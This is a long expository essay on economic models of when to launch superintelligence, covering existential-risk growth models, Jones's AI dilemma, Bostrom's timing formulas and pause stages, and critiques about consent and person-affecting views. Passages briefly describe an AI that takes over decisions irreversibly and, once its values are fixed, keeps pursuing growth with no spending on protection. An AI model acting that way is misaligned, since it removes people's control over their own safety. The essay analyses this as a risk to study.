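Some economists who ask whether faster technological progress in general makes humanity more likely to survive view speed much more favourably. Aschenbrenner suggested in 2020 that people may be living through a "time of perils", in which technology is advanced enough to destroy them but they are not yet rich enough to want to spend much on safety. Faster growth would raise the danger at first but end it sooner.

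Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, develop this idea in two steps. In the first, the yearly danger depends only on the level of technology, A. Let δ(A) be the yearly danger at that level and v(A) the speed at which technology passes through it. Total risk is then

∫ δ(A) / v(A) dA

Doubling the speed of technological progress halves the time spent at each level of technology, and so halves the risk incurred there. If some later level is safe, moving faster gets humanity there with less accumulated risk. If no later level is safe, catastrophe eventually happens at any speed. Catastrophe also becomes certain in the long run if technology stops at a level that is even slightly dangerous.

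The second step explains why later technology might be safer. A planner can give up some consumption to reduce the danger. As people get richer, another unit of consumption is worth less to them and survival is worth more, so the planner spends more on safety. The yearly danger first rises and then falls, as pollution does in some economic models. For the danger to fall fast enough, people's satisfaction has to level off towards a ceiling as their consumption grows.

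In the growth model's numerical example, the danger today is 0.1 percent a year and humanity's chance of long-run survival is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, while a one-year delay in the timing example above raises it by 1.9 points. The results differ because the danger in the growth model is a state risk, whereas most of the danger in the timing model is the step risk of launch.

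Trammell and Aschenbrenner take up step risk too. They let the yearly risk depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Without any policy response, doubling the speed multiplies the risk incurred at each level of technology by

2^(ζ − 1)

The first model is the case ζ = 0, where doubling the speed halves the risk. At ζ = 1, speed makes no difference, because each new technology carries the same danger however quickly the next one follows. At ζ = 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk. An ideal planner who is already spending on safety would respond to faster progress by spending more. With the parameter values from their example, acceleration would then lower the risk unless ζ exceeds 5. But they caution that the model overstates this effect, because it assumes one safety measure can protect against several simultaneous experiments at no extra cost.

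The argument may not hold when AI itself is the main danger, because it assumes that everything relevant to safety speeds up together. The paper gives a counterexample that closely resembles AI. If safety measures improve on their own schedule while dangerous technology speeds up, a total risk that was finite can become infinite, which reduces the chance of survival to zero. AI would fit this case if it improved itself while alignment research still depended on calendar time.

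The spending response is also slow. In their simulation, the yearly danger starts to fall about 25 years from now, which would help little if superintelligence comes one year after AGI. A commenter on an early draft, in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, also objected that fear of being conquered by rivals can drive spending on dangerous technology no matter how rich people are.

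The argument is stronger against stopping forever. In a later version, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) stress that stagnation isn't safe if any risky technology already exists, and that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero. In the timing model, too, any constant background risk makes the chance of surviving an endless wait zero, so humanity should eventually launch even a fairly dangerous system.

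### How much extinction risk growth is worth

Other models calculate how much risk is worth accepting for greater wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year and carries a fixed yearly chance of killing everyone. In his model, society should keep using the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption, exceeds the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average yearly consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is now worth roughly six years of consumption.

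At a risk of 1 percent a year, the ratio is ten, and it makes sense to start running the AI. How long to continue depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption brings the same benefit, society runs the AI for 40 years. Over that time, consumption grows 55-fold and humanity has a one-in-three chance of dying out. With a risk aversion of 2, a common value in economics, society stops after 4.5 years and accepts a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the ratio is only five, and society shouldn't start. Jones calls these risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how sensitive the answer is.

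A second version replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk, which more closely resembles an AI launch. With a risk aversion of 2, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is 4.9 percent for 10 percent growth. Infinite consumption raises it only to 7.1 percent, because there is a limit to how much satisfaction wealth can bring. If AI also halves the death rate, the highest acceptable risk for 10 percent growth rises to 29 percent, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does.

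One of these results seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*. Giving more weight to the future should make people more cautious, and it does when there are no gains in health. The risk of extinction they would accept for infinite wealth then falls to about 3 percent. With gains in health, however, it rises to 91 percent, because all future generations would live longer too.

That figure assumes that society must either take the gamble now or keep today's death rate forever. If it can wait twenty years and then launch more safely, later generations still get the longer lives, and on the impersonal view the loss is small. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while safety work is still lowering the risk, and that the calculation applies once safety work can no longer do so. The limits therefore concern how much risk to accept when waiting no longer helps, so they don't show that waiting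 is a mistake.

*'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) adds pauses to the model. In August 2025, Houlden corrected a coding error in the original results and found that a pause of some length was best in some cases that the first version had missed.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) considers an AI that takes over most important decisions, after which people can't regain control. It compares a world without such an AI, where the economy grows at 1.75 percent a year, with one where the economy grows far faster but humanity may die out. If wealth can raise people's satisfaction only up to a limit, a planner acting for everyone would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might reject the technology if some risk remained. If there is no limit, the prospect of wealth can outweigh the risk of extinction, though the planner would still pay a lot for safety.

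Their model is about AI, so there is less doubt that it applies. But in it, a world without the AI has no existential risk, which amounts to setting s to zero in the timing model. The stopping level for launch risk would then also be zero, and humanity should wait as long as any improvement was possible. Adding even a small background risk would weaken the case for permanent refusal, but not the case for spending on safety.

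Growiec and Prettner also explain why society might never respond to danger as the growth models require. If an AI's values become fixed before anyone notices that growth is making the world more dangerous, the AI may keep pursuing growth and spend nothing on protection. Greater wealth can pay for more safety only if people still control the spending. They add that the decision may fall to a few political leaders or company heads who are much less cautious than the average person.

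### Guesses behind the numbers

Nobody has measured p0, s or r, and errors in some of them matter more than errors in others. Surveys of researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for the probability of catastrophe from AI, while the AI Futures Project estimates 75 percent if development proceeds at full speed. These figures don't all measure the same thing, but if we use them as rough values of p0, the best wait in the example rises from 16 years at 5 percent to 42 years at 75 percent, so a fifteenfold increase in p0 multiplies the wait by less than three.

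The usual figure for s, 0.1 percent a year, comes from the Stern Review on climate change and is more a convention than an estimate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite research that puts natural extinction risk below one in 870,000 a year. If s were that low, the best wait would be 93 years. So the case for hurrying depends on dangers that people create, which are much harder to estimate from history.

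Some of those dangers come from AI already in use. In Gan's scenario, just running the first model that fully automates coding carries a risk of catastrophe of about 0.24 percent a month, or nearly 3 percent a year, before safety research lowers it. If s were that high and launch risk fell by only 10 percent a year, no delay would raise the chance of survival. A pause still helps in Gan's scenario because safety research there is far more productive.

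A pause that never ended would also be a catastrophe by the definition in *Astronomical Waste*. Suppose a pause has a 0.5 percent chance each year of becoming permanent. This is equivalent to adding 0.5 percentage points to background risk, and it cuts the best wait from 29 years to 12. People who want a long pause therefore have good reason to care about how it would end.

The largest uncertainty is r, the rate at which research reduces later danger. Gan assumes that a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger, or about 64 percent in a year. In the basic example, this rate shortens the best wait from 29 years to 5. Gan chose the rate, rather than measuring it, to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict oversight could reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, treating that oversight as a 12-month pause. The rate has no support independent of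 that judgement.

The model also assumes that safety improves as time passes, but safety may depend on capability instead. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting, which happens as time passes with the technology held fixed, from learning by doing, which happens only as people scale the technology up. Some side effects may become visible only when a technology is both widespread and old enough. If all useful learning comes from doing, r is zero during a full pause, and the pause adds background risk without improving safety.

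A mixed case seems more likely. Suppose research on a fixed generation of models starts by lowering launch risk 10 percent a year, but that rate halves every five years as good ideas run out. The wait that gives the best chance of survival falls from 29 years to about 18, and that chance falls from 96 to 88 percent. Waiting is still well worth it, but it can no longer bring launch risk below about 9 percent. Lowering the risk further would require building and studying a somewhat stronger model.

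Where both kinds of learning matter, Koh and Sanguanmoo favour a speed limit that regulators adjust as evidence comes in. They prove this gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how a company learns or how much it cares about harm to others. The proof assumes that nobody can reverse a technology once it has scaled up, which makes slow steps valuable because they keep the option of stopping. It doesn't determine how high the limit should be, and setting it would still require an estimate of how much people learn from each year of waiting.

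## When delay raises an individual's chance of survival

For people alive today, the main danger in waiting is dying of age or disease. Nearly all of them will die within a century unless medicine improves enormously, and superintelligence might bring about such an improvement. The background risk of human extinction, by comparison, may be 0.1 percent a year. In the 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom looks for the launch date that would be best for people now alive, and leaves future generations for a separate analysis.

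Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery for severe heart disease. Without a bypass operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation might kill them, but if it succeeds they gain many years in better health. They may want to wait if a more skilful surgeon will soon be available, though they could die in the meantime. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which some critics use, because a healthy person can safely decline to play Russian roulette. He argues that people who will otherwise die of old age, like the heart patient, have no safe option.

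### Launching now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age of the world's population (a little over 30). Superintelligence could lead to medicine that holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. People would still die of accidents and other causes, but they would live another 1,400 years on average.

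If launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If life after launch were also twice as good, so that each year counted double, the limit would be 98.6 percent.

The 97 percent limit is so high almost entirely because it assumes that superintelligence would stop ageing, so someone who doubts that it could has no reason to accept the figure. If success added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would fall to 33 percent. The limit is one minus the ratio of remaining life expectancy without success to remaining life expectancy with it, so it is 50 percent if success doubles remaining life and 80 percent if success multiplies it by five.

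The average also doesn't show who benefits. Suppose the treatments reached only a tenth of people and everyone else kept their 40 years. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would still be 176 years. By the same arithmetic, a risk of up to 77 percent would be acceptable, even though nine in ten people would face it without gaining any life expectancy.

In this model, catastrophe means that everyone dies. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case the tolerable probability of misalignment could be higher than 97 percent. Some commenters on the paper reply that survivors could be worse off than the dead, for instance if whoever controlled the AI kept everyone else in permanent servitude. The model omits such outcomes, and giving them any weight would lower the tolerable probability.

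A bigger problem with using the 97 percent figure in policy is that few people who want a delay want a permanent one. Someone who can wait for a safer launch should accept much less risk today.

### How long to wait

Let m0 be the yearly death rate before launch, which is 1/40 or 2.5 percent, and m1 the rate after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400. As in the humanity-level model, launch risk starts at p0 and falls at the rate r. If launch comes after t years, expected remaining life is

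E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − p0·e^(−rt)) / m1

The first term counts the years people live before launch, and the second counts the years they can expect afterwards.

Waiting a little longer makes launch safer, but some people die during the wait and lose their chance of a very long life. The gain and the loss balance when launch risk has fallen to

p = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

and launch risk reaches that level after

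t* = (1/r) · ln[p0 · (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

years. When safety work lowers launch risk by 10 percent a year, the stopping level is 18.6 percent. A launch risk of 20 percent gets there in about 8 months, and one of 50 percent in a little over 9 years. When safety work lowers launch risk by only 1 percent a year, the stopping level is 69 percent. A launch risk of 50 percent is already below that, so the formula recommends launching at once.

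It may seem strange that slow safety progress is a reason to launch at even odds of extinction. But at that rate a year's wait lowers the risk by only half a percentage point, while 2.5 percent of people die. Very fast progress also favours an early launch, as it did for humanity. For a starting risk of 50 percent, the best waits are:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
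| 3% | 4.4 years |
| 5% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

Waits of several decades require both a very high starting risk and slow progress. With a starting risk of 95 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the best wait is 31 years. (Bostrom's table has 14.3 years for this case, apparently a misprint, because the formula gives 31.4.)

With a 20 percent risk and 10 percent progress, the best wait was 29 years for humanity, compared with 8 months for an individual. The two formulas are nearly identical, but the individual's uses a death rate of 2.5 percent a year instead of an extinction risk of 0.1 percent, which makes the yearly risk of waiting 25 times as high. The next table shows the effects of different waits by each measure.

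| Wait | Launch risk | Average remaining life | Humanity's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1,120 years | 80% |
| 8 months | 18.6% | 1,121 years | 81% |
| 5 years | 11.8% | 1,094 years | 88% |
| 10 years | 7.0% | 1,023 years | 92% |
| 29 years | 0.9% | 692 years | 96% |

The best wait for individuals is therefore not very sharply defined. Waiting 5 years instead of 8 months reduces the average person's expected life by about 2 percent and raises humanity's chance of survival by about 6.4 percentage points. Eight months is best only for someone who gives future generations no weight, and someone willing to give up a tenth of their expected life for them would wait nearly 11 years.

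In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder worries that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish actors should accept riskier gambles than humanity should. A ruler who was sure that a launch would be fatal wouldn't launch. If a new technique cut the risk to 90 percent, the now-or-never calculation would favour launching, exposing everyone else to the same risk.

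### Patience, quality of life and caution

So far, a year of life has counted the same whether it comes next year or in a thousand years. Bostrom relaxes this assumption by first discounting future years by 3 percent a year. He then also assumes that life after launch is twice as good as life before it, and finally adds risk aversion.

| Model | 20% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 1% progress |
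|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 months | 9.4 years | No wait |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Also with life twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | No wait |
| Also with risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting favours delay because most of the benefit of success lies centuries away. At 3 percent, an expected 1,400 years after launch is worth only about 33 years today, while the 40 years people can expect without launch are worth about 18. Success is then worth less than twice as much as staying alive without it, instead of 35 times as much, and the now-or-never limit falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. In the timing formula, the discount rate ρ appears only in the numerator:

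t* = (1/r) · ln[p0 · (m0 + ρ + r) / (m0 − m1)]

A better life after launch favours launching sooner, but only up to a point. With 3 percent discounting and 10 percent safety progress, even an infinitely good future wouldn't justify launching immediately at a risk above 34 percent. Once the future is good enough, what matters most is the chance of reaching it, and a short wait still improves that chance.

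A higher quality of life after launch can also reverse the effect of impatience. When life is equally good before and after launch, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the best wait in the middle column from 10.4 to 12.5 years. When life is twice as good after launch, the same increase shortens the best wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

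For risk aversion, Bostrom uses a standard function from economics called constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA. It gives x years of life, after adjusting for quality and discounting, the value

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

Every extra year counts the same when γ is zero, but each counts for less than the one before when γ is higher. Bostrom sets γ at 0.26, a typical figure from studies of how people value longer and shorter lives.

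This is mild caution. Ignoring discounting, someone with 40 years left and a γ of 0.26 would accept a coin flip between immediate death and having more than about 102 years left. Bostrom thinks few people would accept such a flip to double their remaining life, and many would probably refuse it even for two and a half times as much. The studies also measured preferences over ordinary lifespans, so applying their results to a life of 1,400 years is a guess. If people are more cautious than this, the waits would be longer.

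### The cost of a year's delay depends on when it comes

The model's 2.5 percent annual death rate is much too high for the next few years. At that rate, more than 200 million of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people would die this year. The actual number, at 170,000 deaths a day, is about 62 million, or 0.75 percent. People can still have 40 years left on average because most of them will die when they are old. The model instead applies the same death rate to a 30-year-old and a 90-year-old.

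The error affects the timing because the cost of waiting one more year depends on how many people die in that year. If h(t) is the death rate at time t among people who are alive today, the wait should end when

p = (h(t) − m1) / (h(t) + r)

With a death rate of 0.75 percent and safety progress of 10 percent, this stopping level is 6 percent instead of 18.6 percent. If the death rate stayed at 0.75 percent and the launch risk started at 20 percent, the best wait would be about 11 years instead of 8 months.

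The death rate will rise as these people age. A rough way to allow for this is to let the rate grow by a constant percentage each year, chosen to keep average remaining life at 40 years. That percentage is 3.8, and the rate reaches Bostrom's 2.5 percent only after about 32 years. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the best wait is 8.4 years, when launch risk is about 8 percent. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait is 15 years instead of 9. If that 50 percent risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the best wait is almost 8 years instead of none, though the gain is small.

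An exact answer would need death rates for every age group, and this rough calculation probably underestimates the best wait. The average lifespan of 73 years includes people who die young, so those who have reached 30 can expect to live longer than that. Average remaining life is therefore probably more than 40 years, and the death rate probably rises more slowly than assumed here. But the calculation also assumes that treatments arrive on the day of launch. If they took another ten years, the best wait would fall to about 6 years, because a delay would then postpone treatment for people who are ten years older and more likely to die.

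With these death rates, the best launch date for the average person alive today is the spring of 2035. The table compares this with the default dates in the four cases, using the same 20 percent starting risk and the same assumption that safety progress doesn't depend on which AI systems exist.

| Case | Superintelligence by default | Yearly death rate then, among people alive today | Average remaining life if launched then | Best change to the date | Gain |
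|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near arrival, short gap | 2029 | 0.8% | 1,170 years | Delay 5 years | 30 years |
| Near arrival, long gap | 2043 | 1.4% | 1,150 years | Speed up by 9 years | 50 years |
| Far arrival, short gap | 2047 | 1.6% | 1,100 years | Speed up by 13 years | 100 years |
| Far arrival, long gap | 2061 | 2.8% | 840 years | Speed up by 27 years | 360 years |

With the uncorrected death rate, the best launch date would be in 2027, and people alive today would want to speed up in all four cases. With the correction, they would want to delay when arrival is near and the gap is short, which is also when delay helps humanity most. In that case, the two measures differ only in how long to wait, 5 years or 26. When arrival is far and the gap is long, going faster is better by both measures.

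In the two middle cases, humanity would gain from a later date and people alive today from an earlier one. But in these cases humanity would gain about 1 percentage point or less from the best delay, while the average person would gain 4 to 9 percent of their remaining life from speeding up. Someone who cares about both can reasonably want to slow down if they expect superintelligence by 2029 and to speed up if they expect it after 2060.

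The far cases are also the hardest to calculate, because medicine may improve before superintelligence arrives. Bostrom supposes we learn that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90 percent within five years. Most people alive today could then expect to survive a 50-year wait, and they would be less likely to die during it than during a ten-year wait now. One commenter complains that Bostrom models such a breakthrough but never estimates how likely it is. In reply to another, Bostrom says that longevity research has been slow so far but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. Clinical trials would still take years, so this possibility matters much more for a launch in 2061 than for one in 2029.

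In the basic model, the best wait gets shorter as time passes, because each year of safety work leaves less risk to remove. This answers another commenter, who suspects that a three-year wait might still be best a year from now, so that the launch date would keep receding. The date can still move back somewhat, because each year's newborns join the people whose interests count, which keeps the average death rate low. If that rate stayed near 0.75 percent, a planner who always counted everyone alive at the time would launch after about 11 years instead of 8.

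### Old and young, sick and healthy

No single launch date suits everyone, because people die at very different rates. As an illustration, suppose the yearly death rate is 0.1 percent at age 30 and doubles every nine years, reaching 1 percent at 60 and 4.7 percent at 80. This is roughly the pattern in rich countries. If launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best waits at each age are:

| Age today | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
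|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 years | 23 years |
| 45 | 11 years | 16 years |
| 60 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 70 | 1 year | 7 years |
| 80 | No wait | 3 years |

A 30-year-old is better off waiting until launch risk falls to 3 percent, after which the danger of waiting outweighs the benefit. An 80-year-old should accept a 20 percent risk today but would do better to wait if the risk were 50 percent. Illness, like old age, raises the risk a person should accept. Someone with an even chance of dying within a year should accept any launch risk below 87 percent if a successful launch would cure them in time.

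People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick, the poor and the miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. Concern for others may not change the overall balance much, because grandparents might accept a later date for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people might accept an earlier one to help their parents and grandparents.

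Prioritarianism is the ethical view that benefits to the worst off count for more. Bostrom argues that it favours a shorter wait, because the worst off tend to gain more from success and are less able to wait for better odds. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

The strength of the effect depends on what makes someone badly off. If it is having few years left, the old get extra weight and the launch should come sooner, but if it is having lived only a few years, the young get that weight and the launch should come later. Bostrom rejects the second view with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of a drug would let either live to 50. The 10-year-old's claim to the drug doesn't seem any stronger. Bostrom prefers to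 compare total lifespans, which in rich countries also tends to favour older people, because the young can expect more decades of medical progress.

The main exception is the view that about seventy years make a full life and further years add little. On that view, the old have little to gain from a launch and the young could lose most of a normal life, so the wait should be much longer. Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the poor health that usually comes with it. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

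Bostrom doesn't calculate how much shorter the wait would be if the worst off were given priority. The argument also assumes that the worst off would share in the benefits. If new treatments reached the rich decades before the poor, many of the worst off would face the risk of an early launch and die before they could benefit from it.

### Who decides, and whose interests count

Unlike a heart patient deciding whether to have an operation, whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, but wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone takes such a risk.

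When a commenter raised a similar point, Bostrom replied that a cost-benefit analysis can inform the choice whoever makes it, and that the actual process is unlikely to be fully legitimate anyway. That is a fair reason to do the calculation, but it doesn't entitle anyone to act on the result. Seeking people's consent might also change the date. The median person is a little over 30, and at the rich-country death rates above, their best wait would be about 18 years, compared with 8 months in Bostrom's basic model. Even a purely selfish world electorate might therefore vote for a long delay.

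One commenter objects more sharply to the 97 percent figure. Bostrom notes that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. The commenter points out that the model would then justify killing 97 percent of humanity for certain if the other 3 percent got 1,400 years of life each. Nearly everyone would find that monstrous, and a 97 percent chance of extinction is arguably worse because it would probably leave nobody to rebuild. The same argument applies to the more cautious models, under which launching is often best at a risk of about 20 percent.

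Bostrom answers that the simple model is meant to show only when launching raises life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. He adds that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology develop, and that the lottery would leave a few people with far more life than the rest. These replies explain why someone might reject the lottery but accept the gamble. However, they rely on considerations that the model leaves out, so the model alone can't justify the gamble either.

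Other critics think the model misdescribes what people want. One commenter lists preferences that a count of healthy years misses, such as wanting one's children to be happy, the world not to end, or life to remain understandable. Bostrom agrees that people have such preferences, but replies that concern for children favours delay while concern for parents favours speed, and that AI could help people understand the world better. He says the wish that the world not end belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he has set aside for possible future work.

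That last wish may be the strongest for many people, and leaving it out changes the answer. Häggström suspects that an average person, offered a chance of living to 1,000 in exchange for even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030, would think the question absurd. He also calls the paper's explicit restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions while policymakers act on them. Bostrom told a commenter with a similar worry that people may well quote the paper that way. He also said he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct overall, but considers it one element of a more plausible view.

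Philosophers have long disputed the person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome is bad only if it harms someone in particular. *Against Person Affecting Views* (2009) imagines a world in which everyone has been sterilised. People are unhappy about it but carry on with their lives, and then humanity dies out. The essay argues that something can be bad even if it harms no particular person, and that what ultimately matters is therefore the world as a whole. A defender of the person-affecting view can reply that the people who wanted children were harmed. But that reply depends on counting what existing people want for the future, and a model that included those wishes would imply a longer wait.

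One commenter asks what would have happened if earlier generations had followed Bostrom's model. They might have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality, and people alive today might never have been born. The now-or-never arithmetic supports this worry, since by that arithmetic any such gamble with more than about a 3 percent chance of success is worth taking.

Bostrom replies that real governments take an even narrower view than his model does. They give little weight to people in other countries, spend far more on current citizens than on nuclear waste or climate change, and leave large debts to their successors. The commenter answers that giving future people less weight is very different from not caring about extinction. This seems right, and it matters for the timing, since in the basic model someone who would sacrifice even a tenth of their expected life for future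 generations wants to wait nearly 11 years.

Some commenters object to the focus on existing people, but one praises the paper and would go further than Bostrom, arguing that policy should usually serve the billions who are alive now or soon will be. If every possible future person counts, the commenter argues, the living count for almost nothing, and no moral theory with that result deserves to be taken seriously. The commenter also thinks a regulation that blocks a cure harms the patients who then die. Others reply that failing to provide a benefit isn't the same as inflicting a harm, and that rushing could hurt the living through mass unemployment or concentrated power as well as extinction.

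This commenter admits that their case for speed depends largely on the risk being low. So even among those who care only about people alive today, much of the disagreement is about launch risk and how quickly safety work reduces it. In the age table, the best option for a 60-year-old is to launch at once if the risk is 5 percent and to wait ten years if it is 50 percent.

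## At what stage a year of delay buys the most safety

So far we have assumed that a year of safety work lowers launch risk by the same fraction whenever it happens. That is probably wrong, because safety researchers can do things with a finished AGI that they can't do beforehand. If a year of work close to AGI lowers the risk much more than a year of work now, people who want a delay should care about its timing at least as much as its length.

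### Why time near AGI may be worth more

Until AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker models and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can run the actual system in a closed environment, look for failures, raise its capabilities slowly while they watch, and use it for safety research. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall".

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* applies similar reasoning to governments and the public. Legislators mostly respond to problems they can see, and then need time to draft and pass laws, so extra time helps them most when very powerful systems are already in use but AGI is not. People also learn to cope with AI partly by using it. One commenter guesses that time during takeoff is worth ten times as much to alignment research as time before it.

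Another commenter argues that people can still evaluate today's models because they are smarter than the models in at least some respects. Once AI is smarter than the people testing it, they will have to ask it questions whose answers they don't know. If so, time becomes more valuable as AGI approaches, but only while people can still check the results.

The line between "before" and "after" is also blurry. Researchers already learn a lot from current models, so some of the windfall may be available today. What they learn is partly why Amodei now favours slowing down.

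### A model with several phases

Bostrom divides the time until launch into Phase 1, before AGI is available, and a pause afterwards that has four stages. Safety work proceeds at a different rate in each. If g is the yearly fall in launch risk during a stage, the continuous rate is r = −ln(1 − g), and launch risk after spending a time Δt in each stage is

p = p0 · e^(−Σ r·Δt)

The table follows a system whose launch risk is 20 percent when AGI becomes available.

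| Stage of the pause | Length | Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a: first access to the real system | 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% |
| 2b: fast progress with AI's help | 1 year | 25% | 10.5% |
| 2c: easy problems used up | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 8.1% or 6.2% |
| 2d: fundamental research | No limit | 2% | Falls slowly |

The first 16 months of the pause cut launch risk by 48 percent. In Phase 1, the same reduction would take almost 13 years if risk falls by 5 percent a year, or about six years if it falls by 10 percent a year. These rates are illustrative, and the results depend on them.

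Bostrom then finds the best pause for people now alive, using the 3 percent discount rate, doubled quality of life and mild risk aversion from the earlier models. In the next table, launch risk falls by 5 percent a year in both Phase 1 and stage 2c. The starting risk is the risk of launching today, so safety work has already reduced it by the time AGI arrives.

| AGI available in | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
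|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |
| 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | No pause | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

The same few answers keep appearing because they mark the ends of the stages. A risk may justify another month of waiting when progress is 25 percent a year but not when it is 5 percent, so many pauses end exactly when progress slows.

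A later arrival date shortens the best pause because more safety work is done by then. If Phase 1 lowers risk by 10 percent a year instead of 5, a starting risk of 80 percent falls to about 10 percent after 20 years, and the best pause is 3.6 months.

Without the windfall, most of these pauses would disappear. If safety work continued to reduce the risk by 5 percent a year after AGI, then, ignoring risk aversion, launching immediately would be best for people now alive whenever the risk was below about 37 percent.

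If the goal is humanity's survival, the best pause is much longer. If AGI were available today with a launch risk of 20 percent, and background extinction risk were 0.1 percent a year, the best pause on the same schedule would be about 33 years instead of 1.3. But most of the benefit still comes early. Humanity's chance of survival rises from 80 to 89.4 percent in the first 16 months, to 91.3 percent after 6.3 years, and to only 92.2 percent after 33. So people who disagree about whose interests count can still agree that the first year or so of a pause matters most.

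### Hurrying to AGI and then pausing

In the tables above, people choose the pause but not when AGI arrives. Bostrom thinks this is fairly realistic, because technical difficulty and competition largely determine the arrival date, while company leaders or policymakers may have more say over what happens next. But he also works out what people should do if they could bring AGI forward.

The next table assumes that AGI would otherwise take 20 years and that launch risk falls by 5 percent a year in Phase 1. The launch dates come from Bostrom's results, and the launch risks follow from the schedule.

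| Starting risk | Best launch if AGI takes 20 years | Launch risk then | Best launch if AGI can come sooner | Launch risk then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | In 20.3 years | 5% | In 1.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | In 20.9 years | 10% | In 1.3 years | 26% |
| 80% | In 21.3 years | 15% | In 7.2 years | 31% |
| 95% | In 21.3 years | 18% | In 10.0 years | 32% |

With a starting risk of 20 or 50 percent, the best plan is to reach AGI immediately and then pause for 16 months. The best launch dates would be the same whether AGI were 5 or 10 years away by default, because the decision-maker can shorten Phase 1 at will. If AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 80 percent, hurrying gains nothing, because the best launch date is later than the default.

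This is the reasoning behind "swift to harbor, slow to berth". People now alive gain from an earlier launch, and a short pause near the end recovers much, but not all, of the safety they give up by hurrying. With a starting risk of 20 percent, hurrying brings the launch forward by 19 years but raises the launch risk from 5 to 10 percent.

Whether that is good for humanity depends on the background risk. At 0.1 percent a year, hurrying lowers humanity's chance of survival from about 93 to 89 percent, and the ideal would be for AGI to arrive in about 28 years, with launch roughly six years later. If the background risk is above about 0.6 percent a year, humanity should also hurry to AGI and then pause for 16 months. The slogan therefore suits people who care mainly about those alive today and people who think the world is already quite dangerous.

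The calculation also assumes that the windfall would be just as large if researchers had 20 fewer years to prepare, which seems optimistic. Some of their work in the first months of a pause would presumably rely on tools and theories from Phase 1, and without those they might get much less done.

### If ordinary death rates change

Near-AGI systems could make the pause more dangerous. Bostrom mentions the risks of new bioweapons, swarms of autonomous drones, political instability and major war. The same systems could also improve medicine, but probably not quickly. He therefore thinks a sudden change in the death rate around the arrival of AGI would more likely be a rise than a fall.

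The table shows the best pause when AGI arrives in five years and launch risk falls by 5 percent a year until then.

| Starting risk | Death rate doubles to 5% | Stays at 2.5% | Falls to 0.07% | Falls to 0.07%, with a lower discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 80% | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 7.4 years | 22.2 years |
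| 95% | 1.3 years | 5.0 years | 13.6 years | 29.4 years |

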